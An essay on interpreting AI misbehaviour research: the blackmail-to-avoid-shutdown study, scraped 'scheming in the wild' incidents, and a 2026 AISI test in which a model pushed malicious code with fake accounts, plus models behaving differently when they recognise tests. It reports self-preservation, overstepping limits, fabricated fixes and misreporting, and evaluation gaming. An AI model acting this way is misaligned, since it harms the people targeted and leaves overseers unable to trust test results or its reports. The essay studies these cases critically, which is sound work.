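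The third premise depends on how deception is defined. On the behavioural definition, a system can deceive without having beliefs of its own. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a deceiver must mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

The blackmail itself is a poor example of deception under either definition, because within the story the affair was real and the threat may have been too. A better example is a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 instead emailed Kyle's wife, posing as an automated security system and citing a company policy that did not exist. One email cannot show the systematic pattern that the behavioural definition requires. The email comes closer to meeting the stricter definition, because the model had written a plan to "Frame as automated system detection", which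 suggests that it represented the truth but wrote something else. That inference depends on how accurately the model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

Neither definition supports the sceptical conclusion. A model that predicts text can represent the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital and still write that the capital is Sydney. Experiments, such as the one Smith and colleagues propose, are needed to determine whether a particular model has deceived someone.

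Even if the models are only role-playing, it doesn't follow that their behaviour is harmless, though some people draw that conclusion. Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical of most claims about AI survival instincts, told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

### "It wants to live"

The alarmed reading is shorter:

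1. The model blackmailed someone to avoid shutdown.
2. Anything that acts to avoid shutdown wants to survive.
3. So the model wants to live.

The first premise fits some of the results. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs in which replacement was the only threat. But models also leaked blueprints when they faced no threat of replacement. And when replacement was the only threat, seven of the 16 models blackmailed in at most 6% of runs.

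Hinton defended the second premise to Quanta Magazine by arguing that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Mitchell replied that this is an old and mistaken assumption about intelligence, because a person fetching someone a coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them.

Hinton's explanation does not easily account for the replacement-only runs. The model had no assigned goal and was told that its successor would have the same priorities, so it had no obvious reason to protect itself as a means to some other goal. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about their successor. Others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspects that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about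 the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but it could not tell how much each contributed.

In the same essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raised a deeper objection, that a system cares about surviving only if it has to keep itself going, as a living cell does by taking in nutrients and maintaining its membrane. A chatbot's words have no effect on whether it stays in working order. Quanta Magazine concludes that self-preservation must be a system's core goal, not a subgoal.

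This may be right about caring, but it goes too far as a claim about behaviour. A model could resist shutdown with nothing at stake for it, just as a chess program protects its king. "It wants to live" is therefore acceptable shorthand if "wants" has the modest sense of Dennett's intentional stance, but the tests don't support the claim that the model fears death, because none of them measured feelings.

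### Washoe, Nim and Claude

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

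They see a similar risk in the blackmail study. Its scenario ruled out other solutions and put the model under pressure, so it showed that models can blackmail but revealed little about how readily they would do so elsewhere. They also suspect that in many such studies the cover story makes an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver between the two in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

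Summerfield and colleagues also object to the blackmail study's language, which described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The performance is no evidence of what the actor wants or how he will behave offstage.

The study addresses some of these objections. It counted behaviour over hundreds of runs and had control conditions, so its main result isn't an anecdote like "water bird". The dessert comparison doesn't account for what happened when Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage. The model still blackmailed in 37% of runs, down from 96%, and it is hard to describe those runs as following instructions. The actor comparison also has a weakness, because an actor's gun is a prop, but a model playing a villain with a real email account sends real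 emails.

The critics have the better case on wording. In the study, Anthropic says the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", based on what the models wrote before acting. But elsewhere on the same page, it warns that such writing may not faithfully reflect the process behind a model's behaviour. Anthropic could have written "The model wrote out a plan to use the affair and then carried it out", which describes the same runs without going beyond the evidence.

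Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the danger, but they argue that weak evidence will damage the credibility of the whole field. They reject the idea that high stakes justify accepting any sign of scheming. A stronger version of the blackmail study would vary the number of ethical options the model has and report the blackmail rate for each number.

### How people judge a machine that lies

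Most people seem to accept that a machine can lie, though philosophers may dispute it. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked 399 people whether a robot can intend to deceive, whether its falsehood is as much a lie as a person's, and whether it deserves as much blame. Kneer describes the answer to all three as "a resounding yes". The study predates ChatGPT, so people did not need a fluent chatbot to accept the idea of a lying machine. People who argue that a text predictor can't deceive are probably relying less on everyday intuition than on something they have learned about how chatbots work.

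A later experiment with 498 participants suggests that people distinguish between kinds of deception. *Robot Deception* (Neuroscience News, 2024) reports that each participant read one of three stories, in which a robot lied, hid an ability or state it had, or appeared to have one it lacked. People judged hiding an ability or state to be the most deceptive and approved of it least. *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (Johansen, 2024) reports that participants in the same study found some lies for a good cause acceptable. But only one story covered each kind of deception, so people may have been reacting to other details in it.

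People may also judge all AIs by the behaviour of one. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to create an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, participants then thought less of similar assistants, whether the one they had read about was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs or humans in general. They thought worse of AIs in general after reading about an AI's misconduct, but did not think worse of humans in general after reading about a human's.

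If readers of the blackmail reports reacted this way, they were partly right, because most of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle at least half the time. But GPT-4o did so in only 15% of runs, and the tests did not include software that recommends films. Manoli and colleagues also told participants outright that the assistant meant to cause damage, while readers of a news report have to decide for themselves whether the AI meant any harm.

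The New York University experiment comes closest to testing the blackmail report itself, using it as one of its three explicit warnings. The passages that Hou and colleagues used included Anthropic's claim about deliberate strategic reasoning and its statement that it knew of no real cases. The experiment can't show how much the blackmail report contributed to readers' more negative views, or whether they noticed the statement about real cases.

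Nobody seems to have polled the public on what it concluded from the blackmail stories, but the Sentience Institute's surveys provide indirect evidence. The share of Americans who thought that some AI was sentient was 17% in 2024, before the reports, and 17% again in the institute's latest survey. The headlines therefore don't seem to have persuaded many people that Claude could feel, though they may have persuaded people that it wanted to live.

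### Cases from outside the laboratory

Critics of staged tests want to know what models do outside such tests. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for evidence on the social network X, where people post screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. Their study, *Scheming in the wild*, covers the period from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

They searched for posts that mentioned AI and either scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat, and found about 3.4 million. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible its evidence was, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had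 698 incidents.

A score of 5 means that scheming or something related to it is a more likely explanation than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. On a trial set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

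The only incident to score 8 is the closest to the scene at Summit Bridge. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. When one of the library's volunteer maintainers rejected the code, the agent published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this. As in the blackmail tests, an agent put personal pressure on the human who stood in its way, but in this case nobody had removed the agent's other options.

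Other incidents look more like the shop chatbot's false refunds. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and then invented data to make the repair look successful. When challenged, it wrote that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". Another agent failed to start the model its user had asked for and pretended to be that model for seven hours.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often" as in October. The study can't show this, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out. If people had given agents 1 million tasks in the first month and 5 million in the last, the rate would have fallen from 65 incidents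 per million tasks to 64. Companies released several popular agents during these months, so a large rise in use is quite plausible.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and several other problems. Screenshots can be fake, X has unusually many technical users, and most people who see a model misbehave never post about it. The worst harms are also the hardest to attribute to scheming. One coding agent wiped out a company's systems, including two and a half years of students' work, but it may just have misunderstood what its user wanted.

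These cases refute the claim that models lie to users and get around restrictions only when researchers set a trap. So does the later incident at OpenAI, in which a model escaped its test environment and hacked others. But critics who called the tests contrived mainly complained that a staged test can't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and a collection of incidents can't show this either. Companies could estimate it by checking a random sample of their agents' work. Screenshots also don't settle what a model was aiming at. Controlled tests are better for that, since researchers can change one detail and run the test again.

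### Rewriting a headline

Shibu (2025) covered the system card in an Entrepreneur article, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*. The full headline warned that the model would likely blackmail "you" if you tried to shut it down. This turned a result from a fictional office into a prediction about the reader, and the headline's last word, "Self-Preservation", supplied a motive. The line below the headline was much better. It said that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 84% of the time when given a choice between blackmail and deactivation.

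A headline with the setting, the frequency and the main limit could read:

> **In a fictional test with no other way to avoid replacement, AI model chose blackmail in 84% of runs**
>
> *Given more options, Claude Opus 4 preferred to plead with managers by email*

This version keeps the human-like verbs "chose" and "preferred", which the New York University results suggest will make little difference. It drops the claims about the reader and about self-preservation. It is longer than most editors would like, but cutting the exact percentage would be safer than cutting the words "fictional test", because without that context 84% sounds like the risk of using the product.

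An experiment could show whether the new headline works better. Researchers would show each version to a different group of readers, then ask them how often the model blackmailed someone in the test, whether it had ever done so at a real company, and whether the result shows that it has feelings.

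## Reports that models behave differently when tested

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive at Summit Bridge far more often in runs it described as real than in runs it described as a test. If models generally behave better when they recognise a test, a good test result is weaker evidence that they will behave well in real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A different problem arose at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, when a model under test attacked a real person and described that person as part of the exercise.

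### The July 2026 incident

To measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks, AISI asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately let the models use the internet, and that the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

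XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying permitted methods and failing, the model submitted malicious code to a software project on the internet that was unrelated to the test. It then used fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project to accept the code. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, but the model kept trying. Nobody approved the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

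The model called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked them only because it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the run from just before the model submitted its code, this time in a simulator with no internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person and outside the scope of the test. They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the model whether carrying on would harm a real person.

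After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. So the model's mistake about who was real can't fully explain the attacks. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the same gap between their answers about harm and their actions, though for some of them the gap nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

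Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. Mythos 5 gave some very poor arguments that the maintainer was fake. One was that the date was 2026, although the model itself came out in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The model also made this claim more often as the attack went on, although the new evidence mostly pointed the other way. The researchers think training may have rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they had no access to the training details.

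Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm when someone asked, but didn't act on it. The replays don't quite show that the model knew it would hurt someone and did it anyway, because a direct question can bring up a consideration that never comes up during the task. In the replays in which models attacked, they wrote about possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

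### Why did newer models do better?

To see how common this behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, between two and five times each. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models wrote down when they did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
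|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to a single run out of 300 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs, so its true rate on challenges like these is probably below about 1%. But the newer Anthropic models wrote much more often that the task might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect the limits they have been given. Mythos 5 did this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment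 and how much from recognising the test.

Anthropic and AISI disagree less about the cause than XenoSpectrum says. Better training may have contributed, as Anthropic suggests, even though AISI is right that its results can't rule out the other explanation.

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence of restraint, even if it did not detect that it was being tested.

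Two tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond what they have permission to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. On AISI's challenges, GPT-6 Astra did worse, at 32% against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests used different situations and counted different things, so both results may be correct. AISI's figure is especially hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The model may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's separate report on the model, treats this as a limitation. OpenAI's perfect score also calls for caution. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not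 observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Tests can miss bad behaviour even if no model recognises that it is being tested. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour. On AISI's challenges, Mythos 5 scored 60% and Opus 4.8 scored 8%, though Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for text before finishing and might otherwise have scored higher. Anthropic's tests may have included too few long hacking tasks in which the permitted methods had already failed.

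AISI has had some success in making its tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested could not reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from records of real use.

### Three claims that sound like one

News reports on this subject tend to merge three claims:

1. A model says that it may be in a test.
2. Its behaviour is different when it says so.
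3. It changes its behaviour in order to pass.

A model's written reasoning can show that it suspects a test, but a low count of such remarks is weak evidence that it doesn't. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test while it worked on AISI's challenges, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity showed signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts, whether or not it said so.

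Models also make such remarks when nobody is testing them. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's own real use. A model's remark that it is in a simulation is therefore not good evidence that it is.

A test can overstate the danger if the model suspects that its surroundings are fake, and can understate it if the model suspects that someone is checking its behavior.

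The second claim requires a comparison between runs. Järviniemi and colleagues report that models which suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack. As with the blackmail results, something else in those runs could have caused both the suspicion and the restraint. For example, a more blatant attack might look more like a test and also be easier to refuse. Researchers could address this by varying how much the same task looks like a test and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

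If it does, that is enough to make the test misleading, so it counts as evaluation gaming in the behavioural sense. But "gaming" suggests the third claim to almost anyone who hears it.

To check the third claim, researchers would have to vary the consequences of passing. They could tell a model in some runs that the result will decide whether the company releases it, and in others that they will discard the result. The task would look equally like a test in both cases. A model that behaves well only when the result counts is probably trying to pass. One that behaves well in both cases may just have learned to behave well in tests, a habit like that of Smith's whining dog. AISI's comparison of the eight models didn't include such an experiment, so it doesn't show that the newer Claude models behaved well to pass.

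OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning is better evidence of an aim than a remark about tests, but it has the same limits as the written plans in the blackmail study.

(There is yet another kind of gaming, in which a model makes itself look more capable than it is by exploiting a flaw in the task. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for this had attempted it. The models often didn't mention it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. A score inflated in this way says too much about ability, whereas the concern here is with tests that say too much about good conduct.)

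Some headlines went well beyond the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) went on "and admits it is better at hiding", as if GPT-6 Astra had confessed. Liu and Gold of CNN called the July incident the latest example of a model "going rogue". Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) suggested that the model lacked compassion, which nobody had tested for. The rest of the headline said the model continued even when "tests flagged the risk to real people". This conflates the real attack with the later replays, in which the clarifications appeared but no real person was at risk.

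*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) uses a better verb. "Ignored" could mean that the model never considered the harm or that it considered it and carried on, and Järviniemi and colleagues found both.

Reporters can explain the uncertainty briefly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI didn't yet know how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". For the October results, one sentence would be enough: "Newer models attacked far less often, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so researchers can't yet say how much safer they are."

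### What a pass is still worth

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models would misbehave in ordinary use. A test catches 90% of them and never fails a good model. Now suppose some of the bad models behave well when they recognise the test, so it catches only 30% of the 100.

| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models that fail | 90 | 30 |
| Bad models that pass | 10 | 70 |
| Good models that pass | 900 | 900 |
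| Chance that a model that passed is bad | 10/910 = 1.1% | 70/970 = 7.2% |

In general, if a share $p$ of models is bad and the test catches a share $c$ of them, the chance that a model that passed is bad is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

Gaming makes a pass much less reassuring, because the remaining risk is more than six times as high. But that risk is still lower than the 10% we would have assumed without a test. Even if the test caught nothing, the risk would only return to 10%. So a reader who thinks "it passed, so it must be hiding something" has gone too far. The right response is to rely less on the pass and look for other evidence.

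AISI asked for much the same response in April 2026. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued an act of sabotage, while Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. AISI advised caution about all the results, partly because models were increasingly aware of being tested and partly because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

A failed test can also mislead. Suppose 5% of the 900 good models misbehave in the test only because they treat it as fiction. With the 90% catch rate, 90 bad models and 45 good ones now fail, so a third of the failures are false alarms.

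A model's remark that "this looks like a test" is evidence that the model is bad only if bad models say it more often than good ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are bad, and 60% of the bad models say it but only 20% of the good ones do. Then 240 models say it, and 60 of them, or 25%, are bad. Nobody knows the real rates. Good models may even say it more often, if they are better at noticing things.

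Dividing models into good and bad is a simplification. A model may be harmless in most situations and dangerous in a few, as Mythos 5 seems to have been. The catch rate is also unknown, and it is the number that changes when models game tests. Random checks of agents' real work would help to estimate it.

### Five pictures, five readings

No experiment or autumn 2026 poll seems to have measured how non-experts react to reports that models behave differently when tested. The closest evidence is that people who read the New York University team's explicit warnings lost confidence in safety testing, but nobody asked them how much value they still saw in a model passing a test. The reactions in this table are therefore inferred from the pictures.

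| Picture of a chatbot | Likely reaction | What the reader would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Dismiss the report, since a record stays the same whoever looks it up | The model writes each reply from the whole text in front of it, including any signs of a test |
| Script | Accept it, and assume the company wrote special replies for testers | Training can produce the difference without anyone writing it |
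| Word predictor | Dismiss it, since a program that guesses words can't know about tests | Signs of a test are words too, and can change what the model predicts |
| Agent | Accept all three claims at once | The change may have nothing to do with passing |
| Mind | Exaggerate it, and imagine a model that is afraid or plotting | None of these tests measured feelings |

The word-predictor picture could support a much better reading than the one in the table. If a request looks like an exam question, the likely next words are those of a good exam answer, while other words become likely if it looks like a dull office task. Someone who already knows that a chatbot predicts words might need only one more sentence of explanation to understand how its behaviour could change without a plan.

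Thinking of these systems as agents fits them best, since models in AISI's tests worked for many steps towards a goal. Mythos 5 seems to have been pursuing the task the testers gave it, and it hardly ever mentioned an alignment test. But someone who hears that it is an agent could easily assume that its goal was to fool the testers.

People could also reject the report altogether if they assume that only a conscious mind can notice an observer and think that chatbots aren't conscious.

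Researchers could test these guesses by giving people short reports in which the evidence supports only the first claim, the first two, or all three, and asking which claims they believe.

### Volkswagen, a pupil and an actor

In 2015 American regulators revealed that some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as how the driver was steering. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Nobody thought the cars were nervous or cunning, so the example is a very good way to show that a machine can recognise a test and behave differently without feeling anything. It also shows why passing a test may mean little, and that checking behaviour in ordinary use can reveal the problem, as researchers did by measuring exhaust on the road.

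The Volkswagen comparison can lead people to believe, wrongly, that somebody programmed the models to behave differently when tested. People at Volkswagen did program the cars that way, and the company pleaded guilty to crimes. None of the reports on Mythos 5 or its successors describes anything like that, and AISI's best guess is that the behavior is an unintended effect of training. Developers are still responsible for how they train their models, but an oversight in training is different from fraud. The comparison also makes models sound better at recognizing tests than they are. Volkswagen's software was built to distinguish laboratory tests from ordinary driving, whereas Mythos 5 repeatedly described a real person as part of an exercise.

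A model that behaves better when tested can be compared to a noisy pupil who sits quietly when an inspector visits the school. The comparison shows why good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about ordinary days. It also leaves room for an innocent explanation, since a pupil can be quieter around a visitor without having planned to deceive anyone. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes Anthropic's view of an earlier model in similar terms, with the question "aren't we all on our best behavior when we think someone cares?"

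But most people will assume that the pupil fears punishment or wants praise, so the comparison implies both that the model has feelings and that the third claim is true. They may also assume that being watched always improves behaviour. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may behave worse, like a pupil who stays seated during a real fire because they take the alarm for a drill. Pupils can also see the inspector, while a model has to infer from the text it has been given whether it is being tested.

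Sometimes that text is wrong. In separate incidents during its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. It would be unfair to compare Claude to a pupil who misbehaves when the inspector leaves, because Anthropic had told Claude that its environment wasn't real.

Summerfield and colleagues compared a model in a staged scene to an actor playing a part, to explain why its behavior there doesn't necessarily carry over to real use. The comparison fits GPT-6 Astra's results fairly well, since the model usually wrote that what it was seeing was fabricated.

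Comparing a model to an actor could mislead readers into thinking that the model always knows when it is being tested, and that nobody can get hurt in a test. In July, one of the people involved was a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part. The comparison also suggests that a model would stop if it learned that the danger was real, as most actors would put down a gun if someone told them it was loaded. Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 replays with the full set of clarifications.
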